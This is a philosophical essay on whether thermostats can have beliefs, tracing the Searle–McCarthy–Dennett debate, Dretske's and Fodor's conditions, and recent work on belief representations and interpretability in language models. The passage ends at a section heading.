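Searle developed the distinction in a reply to his critics, published in the same journal issue as the article. If Carter believes that he can win the election, his belief is about the election regardless of how anyone interprets him. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality, and other philosophers call it original. The German sentence "Es regnet" is about rain only because German speakers use it to say that it is raining. In Searle's view, the thermostat has no intentional states and merely behaves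 as if it did, which he later called as-if intentionality. We ascribe beliefs to it because we designed it to do a job we would otherwise do ourselves, guided by our beliefs, such as noticing that the room is cold and lighting the fire.

The markings on the dial are like the German sentence. The printed "20" means 20 °C because people read it that way. The metal strip behind the dial is harder to explain this way, because it bends with the room's temperature whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle could answer that this doesn't make it *about* the temperature. A shadow's length depends on the sun's height, and nobody thinks the shadow has beliefs about the sun. That seems right, but then the thermostat lacks beliefs because it is missing something that believers have, and the account based on users and their purposes doesn't explain what that is.

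### A man in the box

Searle's article is famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about computer programs. It bears only indirectly on a simple thermostat, which doesn't run a program. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese symbols and English rules for matching them by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he passes out answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program has only syntax (rules for handling shapes) and no semantics (what the shapes mean).

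Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have some connection with the world. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he handles come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

The robot is closer to a thermostat, because both have a sensor and something to control. A man in a box on the wall could do the thermostat's job by following instructions to close a switch when a blue lamp lights and open it when a red lamp lights. A temperature sensor would control the lamps, and the switch would control the boiler. He would keep the house near 20 °C without knowing that he was heating it. Searle would say that the rest of the box has no beliefs about the house either.

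A critic could reply that the belief belongs to the whole system and not to the man. Searle answered this objection to the Chinese room by saying that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is less convincing for the thermostat, because the man could memorise the switching rule, but the temperature sensor and the other parts that connect the rule to the house would remain outside his head.

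### McCarthy's commentary and Searle's response

The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Searle's article with commentaries from other researchers and his reply. McCarthy wrote in his commentary, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), that Searle had misunderstood him, and that he did not hold the "pantheistic notion" that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when this is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, and when the beliefs satisfy conditions like the ones he had proposed in 1979. In his view, thermostats sometimes meet this standard. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and that it will then turn off the furnace.

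This is a good answer to the charge that McCarthy's theory puts minds everywhere. It is a weak answer to the charge that the thermostat's beliefs are metaphorical, since Searle could tell the child that hers is a metaphor too. McCarthy's condition also refers to what "someone" knows. The child may have no better way to express what she knows about the thermostat, but a heating engineer has one, so the usefulness of the ascription depends on who is making it. Searle meant something very like this when he called such ascriptions relative to an observer.

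McCarthy agreed that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll, and argued that Dr. Jekyll does understand Chinese, provided he meets certain other conditions for understanding. McCarthy also rejected part of the view Searle was attacking, arguing that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. So he wasn't offering the thermostat as an explanation of belief. He wanted to include the thermostat for the sake of a general theory, and was already comparing it with the numbers zero and one, a comparison he repeated in 1983.

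In his reply, Searle said that McCarthy had confused intrinsic intentionality with ascriptions that are relative to an observer. He wrote that we know perfectly well that thermostats have no mental life, and that we speak of their beliefs only because they serve our purposes. He also argued that Dr. Jekyll attaches no more meaning to the symbols than Mr. Hyde does. The only reason to think Jekyll understands Chinese, Searle said, is that his answers would fool a Chinese speaker, and whether that is enough was the question in dispute.

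### Is it a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs?

A theory has to start from some clear cases. If a definition of "fish" includes bicycles, we reject it without waiting for a better one. Searle thinks we should also reject a definition of belief that includes thermostats, and most people would probably agree. Even McCarthy called his claim that thermostats can have beliefs partly a provocation.

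But we can be wrong about cases that seem clear. One commentator compared Searle's confidence about thermostats to the belief that tables are solid, which physics has corrected. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about the structure of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do, he said, someone would have to discover, for example, that by some miracle it had a nervous system capable of supporting mental states.

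This reply makes the second premise seem less like an established fact. If there is nothing left to discover about the thermostat, the dispute is about what a belief is, and Searle can't settle that by pointing to the thermostat again. His example of the nervous system comes from his theory that brains produce intentional states through their particular causal powers, which he allows other materials might also have. Neither McCarthy nor Dennett accepts that theory.

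In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser (1993) makes a similar complaint about calculators. In his view, the intuition that calculators don't think depends on a theory, much as Descartes's intuition that oysters don't have souls did. His case is easier to make than McCarthy's because everyone already says that calculators calculate, and calculating is plausibly a kind of thinking, whereas hardly anyone seriously says that thermostats believe things.

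The thermostat may be more like a circle than like the bicycle. Mathematicians count a circle as an ellipse whose two axes are equal, though someone who has just learned that an ellipse is a stretched circle might be sure it isn't one. They didn't have to discover anything new about circles to adopt this wider definition. It is more useful because most of what is true of ellipses is also true of circles. A wider concept of belief would need a similar justification, by helping to explain people and animals as well as thermostats.

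Searle accepted that a future science might replace belief with a concept that puts thermostats and people on a single continuum, but he insisted that under our present concept people have beliefs and thermostats don't. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who says that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the ordinary sense, but it begs the question against someone who proposes a wider concept and can show that it is useful. McCarthy's 1979 position had elements of both views.

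### Dennett's definition of a believer

Dennett agrees with Searle that belief is objective, but he thinks we can detect it only through a method of prediction he calls the intentional strategy, or intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. As a rule, we ascribe to it all the true beliefs relevant to its interests that its experience has made available.

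Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict a thermostat's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it works as its designer intended, and predict that if we set the dial to 20, the room will stay near 20 °C. We take the intentional stance when we predict that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

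Dennett defines a true believer as a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", and he holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He later restated the theory in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), written for the Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind. The thermostat's behaviour is reliably predictable, but hardly voluminously, since we can predict only when it will switch the boiler on and off. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment.

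Dennett also has to stop his definition from including everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit, so ascribing them gave us no new power to predict.

### From a simple thermostat to one that buys its own fuel

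In "True Believers", Dennett begins by "going along with the gag" and giving the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. He immediately says that this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. So he replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, and the letters would then stand for different things:

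| | Room | Water tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the room | the tank | the train |
| F or G | warm or cold | full or empty | fast or slow |
| K | turn on the boiler | open the inlet valve | open the throttle |

Nothing inside the thermostat determines which interpretation of its states is correct. If one of its states is about a particular boiler, that is only because somebody connected the thermostat to that boiler. Dennett accepts that the state has a meaning of a sort, but that meaning can be changed simply by rewiring the thermostat.

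Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it some geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It chooses its own boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each of its belief-like states can now arise in more ways and has more uses in further reasoning. For example, "It is cold in here" might follow from a thermometer reading or the sight of someone shivering, and might lead the device to run the boiler, order fuel or look for a draught.

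A thermostat with these additions would be much harder to reuse for a water tank, because most of its information and actions would be useless there. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its states fit everything it does. Eventually only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

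McCarthy used a similar argument against Searle, who had claimed that people could interpret the symbols in the Chinese room however they liked. McCarthy (1986) imagined listing the Chinese characters in their standard order and pairing them with English words in alphabetical order. The resulting English conversation would not follow any rules we could state compactly. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he added to his earlier comparison with cryptograms that an English text encoded by replacing each letter with another has a unique reading once it is about 20 letters long.

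Dennett thinks that what our own beliefs are about depends on our connections with the world in the same way, except that we have vastly more of them. He cites Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except for some difference we can't detect, such as the chemical composition of what people there call water. If someone swapped you with your double on Twin Earth, you wouldn't notice. A thermostat wouldn't "notice" being moved from a room to a water tank, but a planet would have to be an almost perfect copy of Earth to fool you. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" when improvements to a simple thermostat first give it a real representation of its surroundings.

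Dennett is probably right that there is no exact point at which a device starts to have beliefs, but it doesn't follow that a simple thermostat has beliefs to a small degree. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet some men have no hair at all. A close fit between a device and its surroundings isn't enough for belief either, since a key may fit only one lock and still believe nothing. Dennett adds that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. That excludes the key, but only if we already accept his account of what an intentional system is.

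### Does belief then depend on who is looking?

If a child needs the intentional stance to predict a thermostat and an engineer doesn't, Dennett's definition seems to imply that the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer. Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable. He answers that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

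The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a harder version of the objection. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of our particles. We would be to them what thermostats are to engineers. Nozick asked whether we would have no beliefs from their point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with almost the same effect on the market. If they don't see that all of these are ways of ordering 500 shares, they have failed to see a pattern in the world.

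He also imagines a Martian and a human listening to Mrs. Gardner talk on the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

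This reply is convincing as a defense of ascribing beliefs to people, but less so for the thermostat. An engineer who doesn't ascribe beliefs to it isn't missing a comparable pattern, because her switching rule already covers every kind of thermostat. In the intentional explanation, as Bennett describes it, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. This explanation uses three mental states to account for one movement of a switch, which the engineer's rule explains without any.

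Dennett admits that the intentional interpretation of a thermostat is a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can do without it. The Martians understand our mechanism and we still have beliefs, so he would not accept that understanding a mechanism shows that it has no beliefs. Searle comes close to relying on that idea when he says that we would stop ascribing intentional states to a robot if we could explain its behaviour without assuming that it had them. A complete neuroscience might one day explain our behaviour in the same way, and Searle wouldn't conclude that he had no beliefs. A better question is whether the intentional stance reveals a pattern that a simpler description leaves out. It does for the stockbroker, but it reveals almost nothing about the thermostat. The thermostat only just qualifies by the standard that Dennett used to exclude the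 lectern, and it is hard to see what the stance adds for an engineer.

### Where Searle and Dennett disagree

Searle and Dennett disagree only slightly about the ordinary thermostat. Searle says it has no beliefs, while Dennett credits it with a minimal version of our beliefs and is partly joking even about that. They disagree much more about an enriched thermostat, which engineers have improved until it talks, plans and looks after the house as well as a human caretaker. Dennett holds that it would have beliefs about the house, because having beliefs requires nothing more.

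Searle accepts that if a robot behaved like a human being, we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentional states to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside produced the behaviour by matching the shapes of symbols, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", and Searle thinks the same applies if a formal program produces it. So for Searle, behaviour is only evidence of belief, and learning what causes the behaviour can overturn the conclusion that the robot has beliefs. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in behaving in a way that the intentional strategy predicts. He thinks such rich behaviour requires a very sophisticated internal organisation, since even a ten percent increase in what a system can sense or do tends to make its insides many times more complex. But for him the organisation matters because of the behaviour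 it makes possible.

Searle and Dennett also disagree about whether a state can be about something because it is connected to that thing. Dennett thinks a thermostat has a state about a particular boiler because it is attached to that boiler, and that our own beliefs about boilers differ only in having far richer connections. In his reply to the commentators, Searle imagined that the symbol for egg foo yung in the Chinese room was causally connected to egg foo yung. The man in the room has no way of knowing this, so in Searle's view the connection gives the symbol no meaning.

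Each position has a difficulty. Searle admits that he doesn't know how the brain produces intentional states, so he can't tell us what to look for inside the enriched thermostat. Dennett has to accept that a robot with a man inside might have beliefs about the house that the man doesn't have. Their main disagreement is over whether two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and in all their connections with their surroundings, while only one has beliefs. Searle thinks they could, but Dennett thinks this is impossible because there would be nothing left for the difference to consist in.

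## Whether belief needs learning, error or concepts

Searle was sure that thermostats have no beliefs, but he could not say what to look for inside a machine that did have them. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor tried to say what a system needs in order to have beliefs. Both thought that a purely physical system can have them, so neither could exclude the thermostat simply for being a machine. Dretske's condition concerns how a system got its wiring, and Fodor's what it can respond to.

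### Dretske and the installer

The sensor in many thermostats is a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes because its two layers of metal expand at different rates. Dretske used it as an example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he asked how the meaning of an internal state could affect what a system does at all when physics already explains every movement.

Suppose the room cools to 19 °C and the heater comes on. Dretske calls the fall in temperature the triggering cause, because it bends the strip, which closes the switch. The structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that a bent strip starts the heater. As Ludwig (1993) notes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, the cold doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Something a person did in the past explains that.

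Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend whose garage door is controlled by a thermostat and opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The bending strip in the thermostat explains why the door opened at that moment, but not why a thermostat controls the door at all. An open door might cool the house or let the dog out in warm weather, or your friend might have set it up as a joke. You could trace every wire in the circuit without finding out which reason is the right one.

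Dretske thought that meaning belongs in explanations of this second kind. He started from indication, which is little more than reliable correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and the curve of the strip indicates the temperature. The installer connected the strip to the heater because it indicates temperature, which gave it the function of doing so. Dretske was therefore willing to say that the strip represents the temperature.

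Dretske would not call this a belief. The strip's correlation with temperature affected the wiring only because an installer knew about it and wanted a warm room, so the explanation begins with somebody else's beliefs and desires. *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes at length from an essay in which Dretske says that a recipe for thought cannot list anyone's attitudes or "explanatory stances" among its ingredients. That would be like making candy from another person's candy, which is possible but doesn't explain what candy is. The remark about stances seems aimed at Dennett. According to the notes, Dretske accepted Searle's point that manipulating symbols isn't enough for thought. But he thought original intentionality was so common that you could buy an example, a compass, at a hardware store.

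Learning can replace the installer. Suppose a rat is in a cage where pressing a lever produces food only while a light is on. At first, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but has no effect on its paw. After enough rewards, that state makes the rat press the lever. A brain state that indicated something else, such as a noise, would not have come to make the rat press the lever, because the food did not depend on the noise. The experimenter knows about the light but need not know anything about the brain state. So the rat's wiring changed because of what the state indicated, without anyone having to understand the indication. Dretske says the state is now a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", that the light is on.

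Lockery and Stich compared this sketch with what biologists had found in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. If experimenters shock the slug's tail whenever one sensory neuron in the siphon is active, that neuron's connection to the gill muscles gets stronger, but the connection of a neuron not paired with the shock does not. This fits Dretske's account well. His view therefore has the surprising consequence that a sea slug can have something like a belief about its siphon, while a thermostat has none about its room.

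Ludwig objects that the strip acquires its function only once it controls the heater, so the function cannot explain how it came to control the heater. The earlier fact that the strip indicated temperature explains this instead. The same goes for the rat. A defender could say that mentioning the rat's belief is a way of pointing to the earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't then mention that fact directly.

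His other objection bears more closely on the thermostat. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, or start planning your downfall. My response depends on my other beliefs and desires, and next week it might be different. In Dretske's account, one internal state comes to control one kind of movement, as in a thermostat. The learning condition excludes the thermostat, but the model of belief behind it still closely resembles a thermostat whose wiring came from its own learning.

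### The candle

Beliefs can be false, and Lockery and Stich count this among the essential features of human psychology. On the definition of indication that Ludwig attributes to Dretske, a state indicates that the room is warm only if, given the background conditions, the room is certain to be warm whenever the state occurs, so a state can't indicate that the room is warm when it isn't. Anyone who wants to credit the thermostat with a belief therefore has to show that it can be wrong.

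A nearby flame or draught can make a thermostat respond to a temperature that isn't the room's, but it is debatable whether the thermostat is then wrong. Notes on a physics demonstration from Montana State University say that if you hold a thermostat with its strip 15 cm above a flame, the contacts open in a few seconds. Google warns customers on a help page that a draught from the front door will make a thermostat "think it's cooler inside", and McCarthy thought we could tell a child that a candle fools the thermostat. Suppose the room is at 15 °C, but the heater stays off because a candle is burning under the thermostat. We could say that the thermostat is wrong about the room. We could also say that it is right about its own strip, which is hot, and that we were mistaken to expect it to indicate the room's temperature.

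The room affects the switch through a chain of causes. The air in the room mixes with the air around the thermostat, which warms the strip, which bends. The thermostat's "warm enough" state could be about any link in this chain:

| What the state is about | Ordinary warm day | Candle in a cold room | Strip bent out of shape in a cold room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room's temperature | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
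| The air around the thermostat | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The strip's temperature | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The strip's curvature | Right | Right | Right |

Philosophers call the choice between these rows the distality problem. The closer the content lies to the switch, the fewer ways the thermostat can be wrong, and in the bottom row it cannot be wrong at all. On an ordinary day the strip tracks all four equally well, so we cannot use its correlations on such days to choose between the rows.

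The thermostat's design gives its metal strip a function that it can fail to perform. The engineer used the strip to make the device respond to the room's temperature, so the strip's function is to indicate that temperature rather than its own. If a candle underneath heats the strip, it fails to do so.

Teleological theories of content are meant to give the same kind of answer for things that no engineer designed. On these theories, what a representation represents depends on functions, which in animals usually come from natural selection or learning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A chapter called *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. An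 eagle call is therefore about eagles, not the image of an eagle in the caller's eye, because looking up is no use if there is only an image.

The thermostat's heater corresponds to the listening monkeys. Running it is the appropriate response to a cold room, whatever the strip is doing, so on this theory too the state is about the room. But the monkeys' own survival determines which responses are appropriate for them, while the heater's standard comes from people who want warm rooms. The thermostat can therefore be wrong about the room only by its makers' and users' standard, which Dretske would say is not the thermostat's own.

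An animal's functions can also fail to settle what its states represent. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. Suppose, as Dretske did, that viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't taste bad. A bird that has eaten a few monarchs then avoids both. Dretske's account implies that the state that makes it avoid them represents only foul-tasting monarchs, since the bird learned from eating those. Lockery and Stich reply that, by the same reasoning, if a rat presses a lever whenever a light flashes but gets food on only some of the flashes, its state would represent only the flashes that bring food. Yet the rat can't tell these flashes from the others. If we say instead that a state represents whatever triggers it, the bird's state represents viceroys too, and the bird is never wrong.

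This makes the thermostat's content more definite than the bird's. We can ask the engineer what the strip is for, or read the manual, but nobody designed the bird, and its history fits more than one answer. If belief required only a definite content that can be false, the thermostat would have a better claim to belief than some animals. This is a reason to doubt that the possibility of error is enough for belief.

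### A copy with no past

A device could have sensors for light, humidity and temperature, each weakly connected to a heater. Whenever the room feels comfortable, the residents press a button that strengthens whichever connection has been guiding the heater. The temperature sensor soon comes to control the heater because it indicates temperature, so by Dretske's condition the device seems to have a belief about temperature. If an engineer then switched off learning in this device and copied its wiring into a second one that can't learn, the two would have the same parts and do the same things, but by Dretske's condition only the first would have a belief.

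Whether content depends on a history of learning or selection matters for people, even if it may not seem to matter much for thermostats. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* retells the best-known thought experiment on this question, in which lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and by chance assembles an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Swampman would talk about philosophy just as Davidson did. But he has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so if content depends on such a history, he believes nothing. In an informal survey reported in the paper, this was the main reason colleagues who share a naturalistic view of the mind did not accept teleological theories.

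In Ludwig's version, which involves no lightning, you become convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, has existed for exactly five minutes. You would still feel comfortable explaining that person's actions by their reasons. Ludwig concludes that when we ask why people act as they do, we are not asking about their distant past.

A supporter of the history condition can insist that Swampman has no beliefs, and that we are tempted to think he does only because everyone we have met who talks like that has a past. This is consistent, but a little hard to believe. Another reply drops the requirement of an actual history. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a version of the theory that lets Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can still understand them well as optimised to match the world, just as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves well by the desire to win.

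Lightning could also assemble a thermostat. If we explain Swampman's thoughts by how well they seem designed to match the world, we can explain the switching of both the accidental thermostat and an ordinary one in the same way. Dropping the history requirement therefore removes Dretske's reason for excluding thermostats. Anyone who wants to count Swampman as a believer but not the thermostat needs a condition based on how the two differ now. They differ in many ways, since Swampman can draw conclusions, change his mind, and act on the same belief in different ways.

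### Fodor on paramecia and crumpled shirts

Fodor proposed a condition of this kind in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), in reply to a slippery-slope objection to his theory that thinking consists of operations on mental representations. Critics asked why, if we explain people's behaviour in this way, we shouldn't do the same for single-celled paramecia or even, as Silvers (1989) recounts in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, for paper clips.

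His answer depends on the laws of nature. A property is nomic if some law applies to things because they have it. Temperature and light intensity are nomic. Being a crumpled shirt is not, because crumpled shirts can differ in colour, shape and material, and no law of physics mentions them. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. People respond selectively to crumpled shirts, for example by ironing them.
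2. No law connects being a crumpled shirt directly with anything that people do.
3. So something in the person must make the connection. The senses detect nomic properties such as patterns of light, the person infers from these that the thing is a crumpled shirt, and this representation leads to the ironing.

A paramecium swims away from bright light. A law relating light intensity to its movement would cover everything it does, so explaining its behavior doesn't require a representation. The same is true of the thermostat, because the laws of thermal expansion connect the strip's temperature to its curvature, and the wiring explains the rest. Fodor concluded that neither has mental representations. Dretske allowed that the strip represents the temperature but denied that it believes anything.

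The condition is hard to apply. Someone could build a camera system that picks out crumpled shirts most of the time. Fodor could say that it only detects certain typical patterns of light, and that a good fake would fool it. But people also start from patterns of light, and good fakes fool us too. To tell whether the system responds to shirts as shirts or merely to the patterns, we seem to need to know already whether it represents shirts, which is what the condition was supposed to tell us. Fodor admitted that he had no strict criterion for telling the two apart. He offered only some signs, such as a response that follows the shirts more closely than it follows any particular physical property, or creatures with different information responding differently to the same sight. Silvers judged that counterexamples left Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

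None of this does much to support the claim that the thermostat has beliefs. Its behaviour follows the strip's temperature more closely than it follows anything else, and two thermostats of the same make and setting will do the same thing in the same air. The camera system is the stronger challenge to the condition.

Recognising something as a shirt seems to require the concept of a shirt, and Lockery and Stich describe distinctions between human beliefs that make a similar demand. Oedipus thought it was a good idea to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Fred can believe that there is beer in the fridge without believing that there is ale or stout. The thermostat can't make distinctions like these. If Anna is sitting in the room, the same bend in the strip has to stand for both "The room is cold" and "The room Anna is in is cold", and nothing could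 lead the thermostat to accept one and reject the other.

This clearly excludes the thermostat, but it may exclude too much. The bird that avoids monarchs doesn't seem to make such fine distinctions either. Lockery and Stich suspect that Dretske's cruder notion may be what the study of animals needs, and leave it to further research whether anything as rich as human belief helps explain animal behavior. So if belief requires concepts in this sense, dogs may not have beliefs, which even Searle would have found hard to accept.

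### Looking for beliefs in language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, arguably meets both Dretske's and Fodor's conditions better than a thermostat does. It learns to predict how a text continues, and training strengthens or weakens connections inside it according to how much they help it predict. An internal state can therefore gain control over the output because of what it indicates, even if no engineer knows that the state exists. This is closer to a rat's learning than to an installer's wiring of a thermostat. Language models also clearly respond to whether a text is a sentence of English, which is a good example of a property that appears in no physical law.

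Some sceptics argue that a language model doesn't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and tracking the truth helped them do that. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes another paper in which Levinstein and Herrmann call it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs. In the thermostat's case, we already know all the relevant empirical facts.

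Economists and decision theorists often infer what people believe from the bets they accept. This is hard to do with a language model, which can't collect winnings, but researchers can read every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark to produce its text. Researchers often try to recover the mark with a probe, a small separate program that is given only part of the model's internal state. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein judged that existing probes for belief had failed because they were designed to find the wrong thing.

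They propose four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should tend to match the facts (*accuracy*) and treat related sentences consistently, for example by not marking both a sentence and its negation as true (*coherence*). It should also mark truth in the same way across different subjects (*uniformity*), and the system should rely on it in producing its output (*use*).

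The thermostat has no sentences to mark as true or false, so strictly speaking the test doesn't apply to it. But we can supply a sentence for it, as McCarthy did, and treat the curve of the strip as its representation of how warm the room is. That representation is accurate except when a nearby candle or a draught makes the strip warmer or cooler than the room. The thermostat also does about as well as anything could on use, because pushing the strip with a finger turns the heater on or off. Researchers who alter a language model's internal state have to check whether the change affects what it writes.

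The other two standards reveal very little about the thermostat. It never represents the room as both too hot and too cold, but only because a strip can't bend both ways at once. It has no negations or inferences to keep consistent. Its uniformity across subjects can't be tested, because it represents only temperature. A language model could fail either standard, perhaps by representing truth one way for geography and another way for arithmetic. List describes a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found that models' representations of locations are "unified across different entity types", such as cities and landmarks. That is evidence of something like uniformity, though for places and not for truth.

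A thermostat does well on two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, accuracy and use, which both describe a good sensor connected to a switch. This is no criticism of the standards, since Herrmann and Levinstein designed them for language models. Coherence and uniformity begin to matter only when a system represents many things, and Ludwig's objection to Dretske also pointed to systems of that kind.

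Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more relaxed view of the thermostat. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough for safety, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or have one as its goal. His long-term aim is thought logging, his term for keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

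Since people disagree about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also introduces *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. He says a thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. A thought log for a thermostat would be very easy to keep, since it would need only one column for the reading and one for the set point. We could tell the two apart because the weather changes the reading, while someone has to turn the dial to change the set point.

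This gives McCarthy most of what he wanted without the word "belief", and Searle would have less to object to. But an engineer would learn nothing new from the thermostat's log, since she could write it herself by checking a thermometer and the dial. Chalmers acknowledges that it will take work to say when a system has these attitudes and what role they play in explaining its actions. That work could be very useful for language models, because nobody yet knows how to write the log for one.

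## Whether a controller must contain a model of what it controls

The thermostat's reading and set point don't describe how the room behaves, such as how quickly it loses heat or how much an hour of heating warms it. An internal model is a part of a system that tracks or predicts such things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof of the claim in their title. If they are right, a thermostat that does its job well has a kind of knowledge about the room, whether or not it has beliefs.

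### The 1970 theorem

Engineers often build a model of a system, such as the air traffic around an airport, before they design a regulator for it. Conant and Ashby wanted to know whether this step was optional. In their account, events in the system and events in the regulator jointly determine an outcome. When a hunter fires at a passing pheasant, the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes vary less and zero when the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

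Suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm, and a regulator decides each day whether to heat a house. On a cold day, the house is comfortable if heated and chilly if not. On a warm day, it is comfortable without heating. If the regulator never heats on warm days and tosses a coin to decide on cold ones, the house is comfortable on three days in four on average, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead always heats on cold days, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

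The proof generalises this example. If an optimal regulator sometimes chooses at random, all the actions it might choose in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could lower the entropy by favouring one of them. Since the random choice doesn't affect the outcome, we can replace it with one fixed action for each state. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a mapping from the system's states to its own actions, such as heating on cold days and not heating on warm days.

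In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. Conant and Ashby admit that regulators that aren't models may do equally well, but say they would be unnecessarily complex. They still conclude that the brain must model its environment.

The mapping can be very uninformative because, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, it could assign the same action to every state. In Henzinger's room, where it is always 0 °C outside, a heater with no sensor that ran steadily at 40 percent of full power would bring the room to 20 °C and hold it there. The temperature would then never vary, whereas a thermostat lets it swing between 19 and 21 °C. By the 1970 definition, this heater would be a model of the room, although nothing that happens in the room affects it.

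A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. If the house also had an air conditioner, a regulator that did nothing on cold days and cooled the house on warm ones could make it chilly every day, with zero entropy. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post *Fixing the good regulator theorem* objects that the argument starts with regulators that ensure good outcomes and then switches to entropy.

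Conant and Ashby called the thermostat's kind of regulation, which responds to an error only after it has occurred, "primitive and demonstrably inferior". If ice-cold air hits a cow, its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood cools, but a thermostat has to wait for the room to get cold. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered both kinds of regulation. However, a thermostat with a dead band doesn't map each temperature to a single action, since at 20 °C the heater may be on or off. To restore the mapping, we have to count the room's recent history as part of its state, which their definitions allow.

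### Beliefs supplied by an observer

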